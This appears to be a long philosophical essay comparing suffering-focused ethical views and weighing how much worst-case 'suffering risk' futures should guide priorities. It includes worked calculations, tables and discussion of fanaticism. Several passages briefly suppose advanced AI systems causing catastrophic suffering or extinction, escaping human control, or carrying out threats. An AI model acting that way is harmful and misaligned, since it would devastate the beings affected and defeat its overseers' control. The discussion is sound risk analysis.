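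Three imaginary futures show where moral views disagree. In Empty, nobody exists. In Garden, 100 people live happy lives with ordinary pains. In Galaxy, a million people live equally happy lives and another 10,000 live in constant torment. None of these people exist yet. Suppose each happy life contains 20 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, and each tormented life contains 100 units of suffering and no happiness. Garden then has 2,000 units of happiness and 100 of suffering, while Galaxy has 20 million units of happiness and 2 million of suffering.

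### Equal weight

A classical utilitarian subtracts total suffering, S, from total happiness, H:

V = H − S

Garden is worth 1,900 and Galaxy 18 million, so Galaxy is by far the best of the three, despite the 10,000 people in torment.

The best argument for this rule starts from choices people make in their own lives. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), the philosopher Toby Ord mentions sprinting for a bus to reach the theatre on time. If a little discomfort leads to a greater pleasure, the run seems to improve the runner's life, and it would be odd to call the outcome morally worse when it affects nobody else. Classical utilitarians weigh suffering against happiness in the same way when they fall on different people.

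Classical utilitarians can still spend most of their effort on suffering. Ord thinks relieving suffering is often more effective than promoting happiness, because the same resources usually do less for people who are already happy. A classical utilitarian may also believe that the world contains more suffering than happiness. Mogensen (2022) notes in *The weight of suffering* that a cod may leave a million or more young, almost none of which survive to breed, so a large share of animal lives may be short and end painfully. Both reasons rest on beliefs about facts, whereas the *Suffering-Focused Ethics (SFE) FAQ* points out that suffering-focused ethics doesn't depend on how much suffering and happiness most lives contain.

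### Exchange rates

The mildest suffering-focused views multiply suffering by an exchange rate, k:

V = H − kS

With k = 1, this is classical utilitarianism. Galaxy is worse than Empty once k passes 10, and Garden is also worse than Empty once k passes 20. Two people who both give suffering extra weight can therefore disagree about whether ordinary happy lives make the world better.

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument for giving suffering extra weight. Popper wrote that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, while there is no similar call to make a man happier when he is doing well anyway. Ord suspects that this reaction comes partly from a wish to help whoever is worst off, and asks whether we would rather spare a very fortunate person a minor pain or give some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. Most people would probably at least hesitate, which suggests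 that concern for the worst off explains part of Popper's intuition. It need not explain all of it, since we can care about both suffering and the worst off.

A harder problem is what k measures, because happiness and suffering have no obvious common unit. If we define the units by moral importance, k is 1 by definition. If we define them by how much they add to or take from a person's well-being, Ord argues that any k above 1 can lead to choices that are worse for everyone. Suppose everybody wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 of happiness. Each person gains 5 units of well-being, but with k = 3 the trade is worth 10 − (3 × 5) = −5, so someone using that rate would have to stop it.

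DiGiovanni suggests two ways to give k a meaning. The first is to compare people's judgements. If one person would accept an extra kidney stone in exchange for a thousand more experiences of falling in love, and another would not, the second person's ethics are more suffering-focused. The second way is to use a unit with no moral content, such as the intensity of an experience or the energy the brain uses to produce it. A unit of agony might then harm a person far more than a unit of joy benefits them, and Ord's objection would not apply. But a classical utilitarian could accept the same k, because the disagreement would be about how bad pain is for the person who feels it.

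In Ord's example, the people who suffer also receive the happiness that makes up for it, whereas the tormented people in Galaxy get nothing from the happiness of the others. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick's complaint that a person sacrificed for others gets no "overbalancing good" in return. Utilitarians reply that everyone who would benefit is also a separate person with only one life, and that nobody can reasonably demand a veto over every trade-off. Someone who agrees with Nozick can hold that happiness offsets an equal amount of suffering within one life, but that much more happiness is needed when it belongs to somebody else.

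### Suffering that no happiness can outweigh

Negative utilitarians give suffering even more weight. On the absolute version, only suffering counts, so V = −S. On the lexical version, happiness counts only as a tie-breaker between outcomes with equal suffering, much as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match. Both versions rank Empty first, Garden second and Galaxy last. The concern with suffering is older than negative utilitarianism. Knutsson and Vinding point out that some of the main strands of Buddhist ethics give special priority to reducing it.

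Ord objects to lexical negative utilitarianism by imagining a utopia in which one person pricks a thumb on a rose thorn. The view would require reducing everyone to a life with no pleasures beyond muzak and potatoes if that prevented the pinprick, even though the person spared it would also be far worse off.

The philosopher Simon Knutsson answers such objections in *The world destruction argument* (2019) by denying that positive well-being exists. On this account, what we call pleasure is the absence of pain, trouble and worry, and he reports that even major accomplishments have mainly brought relief. If he is right, a dull life is worse than a utopian one only to the extent that people feel bored or frustrated in it. Other people describe their best experiences very differently. *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes Bertrand Russell, who would often have given up the rest of life for a few hours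 of the ecstasy of love. Knutsson thinks the disagreement may only be about how we label experiences, in which case neither side could prove its view.

One can also accept that happiness is good but deny that it cancels suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering* attributes this view to the philosopher Clark Wolf, who thinks pleasure is not a true opposite of suffering.

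The lexical threshold view is easier to defend. Ordinary pains can be outweighed by happiness on this view, but extreme suffering cannot. Its supporters put Garden first, because its people have only ordinary pains, and Galaxy last. Mogensen derives a version of it from two premises that many people would accept:

1. Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are almost but not quite worth living.
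2. However many happy lives we add to the world, we make it worse overall if we also add enough lives that are not worth living, even if they are only slightly bad.

Mogensen also assumes that we can compare any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people who fare the same in both outcomes make no difference to which is better. If a single tortured life were no worse than a million slightly bad ones, ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than 10^16 slightly bad ones, which contradicts premise 1. The same contradiction follows for any other number, so one tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad lives. By premise 2, some number of slightly bad lives is enough to spoil the addition of any happy population. One tortured life is worse than that number of slightly bad lives, so no amount of happiness makes up for it.

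Mogensen does not endorse this conclusion, but shows that avoiding it has unwelcome consequences. If we give up the assumption that all populations are comparable, we can still derive that happiness cannot outweigh ten billion tortured lives, a small number compared with Newberry's estimates of the future population. If we count the welfare of people our choices don't affect, our decisions about having children might depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. If we reject premise 1, we must accept that enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of agony.

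Rejecting premise 2 means accepting that some lives are good enough to justify any number of slightly bad ones. Nebel's *Totalism Without Repugnance* develops a theory of adding up well-being that could support this. In a simple version, each life gets one score for what is deeply important, such as autonomy and meaning, and another for trivial pleasures and pains. A slightly bad life scores zero on what is deeply important, so no number of them can cancel a deep good. Torture presumably scores far below zero, but enough deeply good lives could still outweigh it.

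Some people find it intuitively obvious that extreme suffering outweighs everything. They often cite Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose joy depends on the misery of one child in a cellar. A few citizens walk away. Mogensen thinks readers sympathise because the city wrongs the child, and points out that leaving does nothing to help her. Mogensen no longer has the intuition when imagining the child in a distant country, where the city could save her only by destroying its own happiness. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld, however, reports a similar intuition even when nobody uses the victim as a means to others' happiness. The story therefore does little to persuade anyone who doesn't already agree.

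### Whether thresholds are arbitrary

Ord and others argue that there is no right place to put a threshold. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, starts with one person in water at 200 degrees Fahrenheit. It would surely be worse to put 100 people in water at 199.99 degrees, and worse still to put 10,000 in at 199.98. We can repeat this step until the water is only uncomfortably warm. If every step makes things worse, then mild discomfort for enough people is worse than one person's agony. Anyone who denies this has to hold that, at some step, a drop of a hundredth of a degree matters more than any number of extra victims.

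A reader of the post replied that agony may differ in kind from discomfort. A single gamma ray can knock an electron loose when a trillion radio waves cannot, and the brain may switch into a different state when pain becomes severe. These examples support the claim that sharp transitions occur in nature, but not that the moral importance of pain jumps from finite to infinite at one of them, which the threshold view requires.

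The two sides may reach similar conclusions in practice. If the water becomes merely uncomfortable at 105 degrees, the sequence has 9,500 steps, and multiplying the victims by 100 at each step gives a final number of victims with about 19,000 digits. No population could be that large, so someone who thinks each step requires that many more victims would treat agony much as a believer in thresholds does. But if 1% more victims were enough at each step, the final number would be about 10^41, which is below Newberry's highest estimate of future lives. It is therefore more useful to ask how fast the badness of pain rises with its intensity.

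Risk creates another problem for thresholds. Suppose we can either prevent everyone on Earth from stubbing a toe or reduce, by an inconceivably small amount, the risk that someone gets tortured. If torture outweighs any number of minor pains and every risk of it counts, we must always choose to reduce the risk, and ordinary pains hardly ever matter. Bentham's Bulldog argues that ignoring sufficiently small risks doesn't solve the problem, because if the same choice is repeated in enough galaxies, it becomes likely that someone will suffer torture that we could have prevented.

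Bentham's Bulldog also distrusts the intuition behind thresholds, because people are bad at imagining large numbers. They will pay about the same to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. This makes the judgement that no amount of mild discomfort could matter as much as torture less reliable, but it also means we probably underestimate how bad a million cases of torture would be.

### Creating happy and miserable lives

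Some people give suffering no general priority but accept the asymmetry about creating new lives. They think it is bad to create someone whose life contains more suffering than happiness, but at best neutral to create someone with a happy life. On this view, Garden is no better than Empty, and Galaxy is worse than both because of its tormented people. DiGiovanni notes that, for people who already exist, the asymmetry does not make reducing suffering more important than increasing happiness.

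The best argument for the asymmetry is that someone suffers if we create a miserable person, whereas nobody misses out if we don't create a happy one. The philosopher Johann Frick compares creating people to making promises. We ought to keep our promises, so we should not make one we will break, but we have no reason to make extra promises just so we can keep them.

Critics reply that the asymmetry leads to inconsistency. A couple could have no child, or have a daughter, Ann, whose life would be worth either 5 or 50 units of well-being. If "neutral" means "exactly as good as no child", both versions of Ann's life match having no child, so they must be as good as each other, even though Ann would be much better off with 50.

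Defenders can answer that neutral additions make the world neither better nor worse nor exactly as good. This removes the contradiction but creates a new difficulty. Suppose that giving Ann a life worth 50 would take 10 units from her neighbour Bob. That seems better than giving her a life worth 5 and leaving Bob unharmed, because Ann gains 45 and Bob loses only 10. If the first outcome were worse than not creating Ann, the second would be worse too, and creating her with a life worth 5 would not be neutral. So creating a happy person can make up for a harm to someone else, which supporters of the asymmetry usually want to deny. By similar reasoning, enough happy lives might keep Galaxy from being worse than Empty.

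Another way to avoid the contradiction is to let the value of an outcome depend on the available options. Creating Ann with a life worth 5 could then be fine when the only alternative is no child, and wrong when she could have had a life worth 50. Defenders who accept this give up the idea that futures have a single ranking.

### A ceiling on happiness

DiGiovanni reports that, on commonly held views, extra happy lives add less and less value as the population grows, while an extra miserable life is just as bad however many there already are. *Beyond Existential Risk* supports the claim about happy lives by comparing a gamble with a future it calls Common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion wonderfully happy people live at any time, in peace and with very little suffering. The gamble has a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance that humanity soon goes painlessly extinct.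 If no future could be good enough to justify giving up Common-sense utopia for the gamble, even the best possible future is less than a thousand times as good as Common-sense utopia.

The simplest formula is V = f(H − S), where f always rises but never exceeds some ceiling. Because f always rises, the order of our three futures stays the same, with Galaxy first. The ceiling matters only when we choose between risky options. The order changes if we apply the ceiling only to the happy lives and subtract the misery of the others in full. With a ceiling of 10,000 units, for instance, Galaxy is then worth about −990,000.

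| View | Rule | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | H − S | Galaxy, Garden, Empty |
| Exchange rate of 15 | H − 15S | Garden, Empty, Galaxy |
| Exchange rate of 25 | H − 25S | Empty, Garden, Galaxy |
| Absolute or lexical negative utilitarianism | Minimise S first | Empty, Garden, Galaxy |
| Lexical threshold | Avoid torment first, then maximise H − S | Garden, Empty, Galaxy |
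| Asymmetry, simplest form | Only miserable lives count | Empty and Garden (neither is better), then Galaxy |
| Ceiling on the total | f(H − S) | Galaxy, Garden, Empty |
| Ceiling on happy lives only | f(well-being of happy lives) minus the misery of the others | Garden, Empty, Galaxy |

*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that even if there is a limit to how good a future can be, there is no limit to how bad it can be. Its example is a future called Common-sense Infernotopia, in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who live very long lives of excruciating suffering. Suppose we could replace this future with a gamble in which civilisation either ends painlessly before the suffering begins, with probability p, or becomes an Infernotopia ten times as large.

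It seems we could always make an Infernotopia twice as bad by making it much bigger, so its badness seems to have no floor. If there were a floor and the Infernotopia were already close to it, a version with ten times as many victims would be hardly any worse, and we should take the gamble even for a modest chance of escape, which seems wrong. If ten times as many victims make the future ten times as bad, we should gamble only when p, the chance of escape, is above 90%. (*Beyond Existential Risk* gives the condition as p below 0.1, which reverses its own definition of p.)

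A ceiling without a floor has an alarming consequence. Let the ceiling be worth 1, and suppose that an Infernotopia in one star system is worth −1. About 10^22 star systems are within reach, so the worst possible future is worth −10^22. If humanity has a probability p of ending up there and otherwise reaches the ceiling, the expected value of its survival is

(1 − p) − p × 10^22

This is negative whenever p is above about one in 10^22, roughly the chance of tossing 73 heads in a row. Nobody could responsibly claim to know that p is lower than that.

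*Beyond Existential Risk* presents this as a problem for ceilings on value, not as a case for extinction. A reader can avoid the conclusion by dropping the ceiling or by refusing to let such tiny probabilities decide anything. Another drawback of ceilings is that our distance from them depends on how much happiness already exists, including in ancient societies and distant alien civilisations. If a great deal of happiness exists elsewhere, our actions change the total only slightly. The curve is almost straight over such a small range, so the ceiling affects our decisions much less.

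### The painless end of the world

In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that a negative utilitarian would have to support destroying the world, because that would prevent all future suffering. Popper answered that he meant minimising suffering to be only one of three principles for public policy. The objection also applies to lexical threshold views if at least one future person is almost certain to endure unbearable suffering. It is weaker against moderate exchange rates, such as k = 15, at which Garden is better than Empty.

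Knutsson replies that classical utilitarians face a similar problem. Their theory implies that it would be right to kill everyone painlessly, even in a paradise, and replace them with beings whose total well-being would be slightly greater. The Center for Reducing Suffering notes that Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, accepts that many common objections to it have counterparts against classical utilitarianism. The comparison is a good reply to classical utilitarians who use the objection, but not to people who think killing is wrong whatever the consequences.

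Mogensen replies by separating what is good from what we ought to do. We can believe that an empty world would contain less of what is bad and still hold that nobody may bring it about. A strict consequentialist can't hold both views, but has practical reasons not to bring about an empty world. Knutsson points out that people with unusual goals achieve more by accommodating what others want. Nobody can be certain that their moral theory is correct, and emptying the world because of a mistaken theory would be irreversible.

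The absolute and lexical views still imply that an empty world is better than almost any populated one. Most people find that unbelievable, which is a serious objection to both views. Mogensen suggests that believers in a threshold could set it at suffering so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever experience it. But someone who takes s-risks seriously will find it hard to be confident that nobody will.

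### Evolution and the strength of pain

It is much easier to cause a human terrible pain than rapturous joy. *Beyond Existential Risk* offers an evolutionary explanation. A predator can end an animal's chances of reproducing within minutes, but hardly anything could improve those chances as much in the same time. Natural selection therefore favoured stronger reactions to danger than to opportunity. Beings without this evolutionary history might have joys as intense as our worst pains.

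This is a good reason not to infer from human experience that suffering must always be stronger than happiness. But Popper's and Nozick's arguments don't depend on that inference, because they would apply even if the pain and the joy were equally intense. The explanation also doesn't make anyone's present agony less bad. And designers of digital minds could create worse pains as well as greater joys than evolution has produced.

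### When we don't know which view is right

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral view is correct. DiGiovanni notes that, on several accounts of how to handle it, we should not always do what seems best on the view we find most likely. It may be wiser to choose an option that a wide range of plausible views supports.

Reducing severe suffering is a strong candidate for a goal that these views share. Removing the 10,000 tormented people from Galaxy, with everything else unchanged, would make the outcome better on every view in the table. The views disagree about adding a million happy people instead, which would be good according to classical utilitarianism, bad at an exchange rate of 25, neutral on the asymmetry and almost worthless near a ceiling. People also disagree about whether pleasure, achievement or getting what one wants makes a life good, but hardly anyone denies that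 torture is bad.

However, this agreement doesn't determine how much suffering matters. Suppose someone is 90% confident in classical utilitarianism and 10% confident in a view with an exchange rate of 100. If we average the views by assuming they agree about the value of a unit of happiness, a unit of suffering counts 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9 times as much as a unit of happiness, which is just enough to make Galaxy worse than Empty. If we assume instead that they agree about the badness of a unit of suffering, a unit of happiness counts for 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.901, and the combined exchange rate is only about 1.1. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists several ways of putting moral views on a common scale and reports that philosophers have not agreed on one. Averaging also fails if one view gives torture infinite weight, because even the slightest confidence in that view would then settle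 every question.

Moral uncertainty therefore gives a classical utilitarian a reason to care somewhat more about s-risks, but not necessarily to put them first. A classical utilitarian agrees that the torment in Galaxy is terrible, but may still think that another project would do more good for the same money. Some people draw the opposite conclusion from moral uncertainty, that humanity should first make sure it survives long enough to work out what matters.

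There is also an argument for prioritising s-risks that doesn't require adding up happiness and suffering. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, argues that it is especially wrong to expose people to a risk of extreme suffering without their consent when the only gain is a "pure benefit" to someone else, meaning a benefit that doesn't reduce anything bad. For example, it is acceptable to drive a little too fast to get a badly injured person to hospital, even though this slightly endangers pedestrians, but not to make a passenger's pleasure more intense.

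Creating new happy people looks like a pure benefit, since they would not miss their happiness if they never existed. Anyone who plans to create a vast digital population would therefore have to justify the risk to those who might suffer, even if happy minds were likely to outnumber miserable ones by a million to one. This argument is mainly a reason not to create such risks ourselves. To argue that we should also spend money on preventing s-risks that others might cause, one would have to appeal to a further duty to protect potential victims.

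## Why the worst outcomes come first

Someone who wants to reduce future suffering, for whatever moral reason, can try either to make ordinary futures less painful or to prevent the very worst ones. DiGiovanni's third premise favours preventing the worst, and it depends on two claims. The first is that a fairly small set of factors, which people alive today can influence, accounts for much of the suffering we should expect. The second is that turning a very bad future into a middling one prevents many times more suffering than turning a middling future into one with none.

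*Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks* (Baumann, 2020) compares three futures. In the first, better technology and morals have ended severe suffering. The second contains about as much suffering as the world does now, because factory farms or something like them still exist and wild animals still get little help. In the third, an s-risk has come about. The third premise is that this last future is so much worse than the second that we should concentrate on preventing it, even though it is less likely.

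### A worked example

Suppose that a typical future contains 10^21 years of severe suffering, and that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a worst case that contains 10^27. The worst case then adds 10^24 years to the expected total, about a thousand times as much as the typical future does.

Abolishing all the suffering in the typical future would prevent 10^21 units. The worst case accounts for 10^24 units of expected suffering, so lowering its probability by a hundredth, from 0.1% to 0.099%, would prevent 10^22 units in expectation, ten times as much.

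The ranking changes if the worst case is much less likely.

| Chance of the worst case | Suffering prevented by cutting that chance by a hundredth | Compared with abolishing ordinary suffering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10^23 | 100 times as much |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10^22 | 10 times as much |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10^21 | The same |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10^20 | A tenth as much |
| 1 in a million | 10^19 | A hundredth as much |

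Many people find it hard to believe that the small cut could be better. Baumann suggests that this may be partly due to a known bias, proportion dominance. People feel it is more important to help 10 victims out of 10 than 10 out of 100, so going from 10 units of suffering to none seems better than going from 100 to 90, although both remove 10 units.

A fair comparison also has to consider how hard each task is. Let p be the chance of the worst case, W the suffering in it and T the suffering in a typical future. Suppose the same effort could either lower p by a fraction c of its value or abolish a fraction a of ordinary suffering. Working on the worst case is then better when

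p × c × W > a × T

In the example, c is a hundredth and a is 1. If the effort could eliminate only a hundredth of ordinary suffering, the break-even chance would fall from one in 10,000 to one in a million. But if it could also lower the chance of the worst case by only a millionth of its value, the break-even chance would rise to one in a hundred. The third premise therefore needs support on how much worse the worst futures are, how likely they are, and how much we can do about them.

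### How unequal the possible futures are

Possible futures fall along a range of severity rather than dividing neatly into a typical future and a worst case. *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes* (2021) measures how much of the expected suffering comes from the worst 1%, 5% or 10% of outcomes. It also uses the Gini coefficient, the standard measure of income inequality, which would be 0 if every future contained the same amount of suffering and close to 1 if a few futures contained nearly all of it.

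The amount of suffering in a future may be the product of many independent factors, such as what powerful groups value and how well they cooperate. Such products tend to follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the amount follows a bell curve. The spread of that curve, σ, determines how much the worst futures matter. In the table, about two-thirds of futures lie within the stated factor of the median.

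| σ | Factor | Gini coefficient | Share of expected suffering in the worst 1% of futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.52 | 9% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.84 | 37% |
| 3 | 20 | 0.97 | 75% |
| 4 | 55 | 0.995 | 95% |

The Gini coefficient of world income is between 0.61 and 0.68. The worst 1% of futures would contain more than half of the expected suffering only if σ were above about 2.3. At that value, about a third of futures would contain more than ten times the median amount of suffering or less than a tenth of it.

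Some familiar evils are about as unequal as this. The largest wars cause a large share of all war deaths, and the largest natural disasters often cause a large share of all disaster damage. It makes sense to concentrate on severe disasters, but hardly anyone prepares for an earthquake that kills half the population. Police forces spend much, but not all, of their budget on the worst crimes. Even factory farming may not dominate the suffering that humans cause today, because fishing and insect farming may cause a comparable amount. This last example, however, compares sources of suffering within one world rather than different ways the world could turn out.

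Part of the spread in possible amounts of suffering comes from questions that don't help us choose, such as how large the universe is or whether we live in a simulation. *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes* therefore compares the steady states that civilisation might reach by how much suffering we should expect from each, given what we know today. It finds only moderate support for the view that the worst outcomes account for most expected suffering, partly because it is unclear whether expected suffering varies between these states by more than a factor of a million.

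That doubt is weaker than it looks because a factor of a million is a very large range. If 95% of possible states lay within it, a lognormal distribution would have a σ of about 3.5, and the worst 1% would contain nearly 90% of the expected suffering. If 99.7% of states lay within it, the worst 1% would still contain about half. The case for prioritising the worst outcomes is weak only if the range is much narrower or the amounts of suffering don't follow a lognormal distribution.

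The best futures could dominate expected happiness in the same way. In *AMA*, an online question session with Baumann, one participant reported that most suffering-focused people they knew agreed that there is a small chance of vast futures designed for happiness, and that on many moral views this chance dominates the expected value of the future. So only people who have already decided to work on suffering can conclude from the inequality between futures that the worst should come first.

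### How likely s-risks are

The s-risk literature contains many arguments about probability but very few numbers. Tomasik gives a 70% chance that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it reduced, but this could happen without the severe outcomes discussed here. Daniel concludes that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, reasoning that they require no new technology beyond what people who worry about AI already consider, mainly superintelligent AI and artificial sentience. DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction, and writes that nobody has made a case for s-risks being highly probable. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* argues that the probability is too high to ignore but accepts that we cannot calculate it precisely.

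These comparisons allow a wide range of probabilities for the worst case. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction caused by AI at 5%. If the worst case in our example is ten times less likely, its chance is one in 200, well above the break-even point of one in 10,000. If it is a thousand times less likely, its chance is one in 20,000, and abolishing ordinary suffering would do more good.

But most of the s-risks Daniel describes also require artificial minds that can suffer, whereas an AI can cause extinction even if machines can't suffer. This requirement matters little to someone who shares the typical view in Caviola and Saad's survey, that digital minds will probably exist one day, but a great deal to someone who is almost sure that computers can't be conscious.

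### Reasons to expect a higher probability

The disjunctive argument is that s-risks could come about in many ways, so the chance that at least one happens is higher than the chance of any particular one. If ten independent pathways each have a 1% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that even if digital minds turned out to be impossible, an animal industry on a cosmic scale would still be possible.

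People often misjudge how likely it is that at least one of several possibilities is true. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites psychological research on the disjunction fallacy, in which people rate "A or B" as less likely than A alone. For example, someone told that a person is quiet and tidy may think that person is more likely to be a librarian than to work in either a library or an office.

But many of the proposed pathways to s-risks share conditions, including advanced AI and large-scale space settlement, so they are not independent. Suppose all ten depend on one event with a 2% chance, such as an indifferent group gaining lasting control, and that each then has an even chance of happening. Each pathway still has a 1% chance, but the chance of at least one is just under 2%. Listing more pathways therefore raises the total probability less than it appears to.

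Uncertainty about our forecasts is another reason to raise our estimate of future suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that some prominent effective altruists expected a million times more happiness than suffering in the future, and regards this as overconfident. Suppose we are 90% confident in a model that predicts this ratio and give the other 10% to a model that predicts equal amounts of each, with the same total in both. The expected ratio is then only about 19 to 1, and almost all the expected suffering comes from the less likely model. Unforeseen developments could also add happiness, though, and the Center accepts that an indifferent civilisation might create happy minds by accident.

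People may underestimate s-risks for psychological reasons. They tend to overestimate the chance of good events, and they find it depressing to think about vast suffering but inspiring to work towards a utopia. Daniel adds that we often judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind, and nobody can remember an s-risk happening. Baumann replies that people can also be too pessimistic, and doesn't know which bias is stronger. People may also overestimate how much control they have over the distant future.

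History provides firmer evidence. Wars, factory farms and the evolution of wild animals have each caused immense suffering, and in most cases nobody wanted the victims to suffer. Technology has also created harms that earlier generations could not have imagined, such as burns from nuclear radiation. These precedents make it reasonable to expect powerful civilisations to sometimes cause great suffering. They are much weaker evidence that suffering will reach a cosmic scale, since all of them happened on one planet and many of those caused by humans ended.

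### Reasons to expect a lower probability

Nobody has observed an s-risk or anything close to one, so every estimate depends on a chain of reasoning about unfamiliar technology. Baumann warns that when an assumption seems plausible, people tend to treat it as certain. If a scenario requires five plausible steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole scenario has only a 33% chance.

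Very few people want to cause suffering for its own sake. Daniel agrees that an AI with this goal is very unlikely, but thinks evil intent accounts for only a tiny part of the danger. Threats don't require sadism, but *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes* describes it as very unlikely that anyone will carry them out on a large scale.

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that a future in which our descendants settle space is probably good on balance, partly because future agents are unlikely to want the exact opposite of what we value. What those agents want could match what we would want after long and careful reflection, be unrelated to it or directly oppose it. A match is fairly likely if they also reflect, since they will probably know more and have more time. If their values develop in some other way, they could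 want almost anything, but there are vastly more ways to be indifferent to what we care about than to want its exact opposite. For example, someone who only wants to build enormous monuments doesn't share our concern about suffering, but doesn't want more of it either.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that a civilisation that uses sentient minds as tools will design them to work well, so whatever those minds feel is a side effect. If a civilisation wants happy minds, it can design them to be as happy as possible and get far more happiness from the same resources. More agents are also likely to want happy minds than miserable ones. They therefore think that deliberately created happiness could outweigh the suffering of minds used as tools, even if most future agents don't care about that suffering.

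This argument is sensitive to its assumptions. When Brauner and Grosse-Holz extrapolate today's world into space, the resulting future is good if they weight each animal by its number of neurons, but bad if they use the square root of that number, which gives insects and other small animals more weight. They also accept that people who care much more about preventing suffering than creating happiness may reach a different conclusion.

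Even if they are right, s-risks may be likely enough to come first for someone who wants to reduce suffering. Suppose the future has a 99% chance of containing 10^27 units of happiness and a 1% chance of containing 10^27 units of suffering. It is excellent on average, but the 1% chance of the worst case is a hundred times the break-even point in our example. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves think that most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents.

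### Whether the worst is easier to avoid

The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that creating a vast and happy future without also causing vast suffering is hard, because many things have to go right. Avoiding the worst outcomes could be easier, since a wide range of other futures would count as success.

The disjunctive argument, that s-risks are very likely because they have many possible causes, seems to conflict with the claim that they are easy to prevent because they are a narrow target. If there are many independent routes to an s-risk, we have to avoid every one of them, as the Center for Reducing Suffering says.

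The two claims are compatible if partial success counts. If there are ten independent pathways to an s-risk, each with a 1% chance, closing one lowers the total risk from about 9.6% to 8.6%. If a utopia needs ten independent conditions, each with an even chance, its probability is about 0.1%, and guaranteeing one condition raises it to only 0.2%. Closing one pathway therefore changes the chance of an s-risk about nine times as much as guaranteeing one condition changes the chance of utopia. This advantage would shrink or disappear if the other conditions for utopia were already likely.

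AI makes the argument more concrete. DiGiovanni points out that it may be very hard to bring the chance of losing control of AI close to zero, but preventing an AI from causing s-risks may require only rough control over its preferences, such as making it less inclined to carry out threats. It may also be easier to stop malevolent people from gaining power than to influence an AI, because people are easier to understand.

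These reasons suggest that the task might be easier, but nobody has yet shown that it is. *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes* suggests that the worst futures may even contain so much suffering because it is hard to prevent in them. For example, a dictator who ruled a galaxy would be much worse than one who ruled a country, but also harder to remove.

### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

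Critics may still object that the case for putting s-risks first is fanatical. In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that a tiny probability of something vast can outweigh everything else. Russell (2021) explains in *On two arguments for Fanaticism* that the view applies to bad outcomes as well as good ones, so that however bad an outcome is, a tiny chance of some even greater disaster would be worse.

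A one-in-a-thousand chance is not tiny in this sense. Daniel also thinks s-risks differ from the hell in Pascal's wager because there is evidence about them. Pascal relied on one ancient collection of books, which gives us no good reason to fear that hell more than a rival one with the opposite rules. Worries about s-risks are based on scientific theories and on what people have done.

The chance that one person's effort prevents an s-risk is far smaller than the chance of the s-risk itself. If a donor lowers a one-in-a-thousand risk by a millionth of its value, there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the donation prevents the disaster. Greaves and MacAskill compare small probabilities in longtermism with the risk of dying on a 500-mile drive, which is about one in a million, and people don't consider it fanatical to wear a seat belt against that risk.

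The comparison is imperfect because a driver's risks add up to about one in a thousand over 500,000 miles, whereas a donor has only one future to protect. But donors' efforts can add up too. If 10,000 people each make that donation, and each has the same effect, they lower the risk by a hundredth of its value, as in our worked example. Anyone who thinks each donor should ignore such a small chance has to explain why they should all ignore it when their combined donations would be well worth making.

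It is also hard to find a sensible rule for ignoring small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a 99.9% chance of ten years instead. That seems a good trade, so the person accepts. The devil then keeps offering ten times as many years for a 0.1% cut in the probability. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than a one in 10^21 chance of working, and they die that night.

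A similar paradox arises for suffering if we reverse the trades. Suppose someone faces a chance of less than one in 10^21 of suffering for 10^50,000 years. The devil offers to cut the suffering to a tenth of its length if they accept having its probability multiplied by about 1.001. Each trade looks favourable, but after 50,000 of them the person is certain to suffer for a year.

A theory can respond in three ways, all of which Beckstead and Thomas find unattractive. A *reckless* theory accepts the whole series, so it prefers certain suffering to an arbitrarily small chance of enough additional suffering. A *timid* theory at some point rejects a trade that would greatly reduce the suffering for a tiny increase in risk. A third kind of theory denies transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

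The most natural way to be timid about suffering is to hold that there is a limit to how bad things can get. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of this, because additional years of misery don't seem to matter less and less. A limit also leads to strange gambles. Suppose 10^10 years of misery is already very close to the limit, and someone must toss a coin that brings those years on heads and an hour of happiness on tails. They should then accept 10^80 years of misery on heads in return for one more second of happiness on tails. Wilkinson (*In defense of fanaticism*, 2020) adds that theories which avoid fanaticism share a drawback with ceilings on happiness, since both make our decisions depend on remote events we can't affect.

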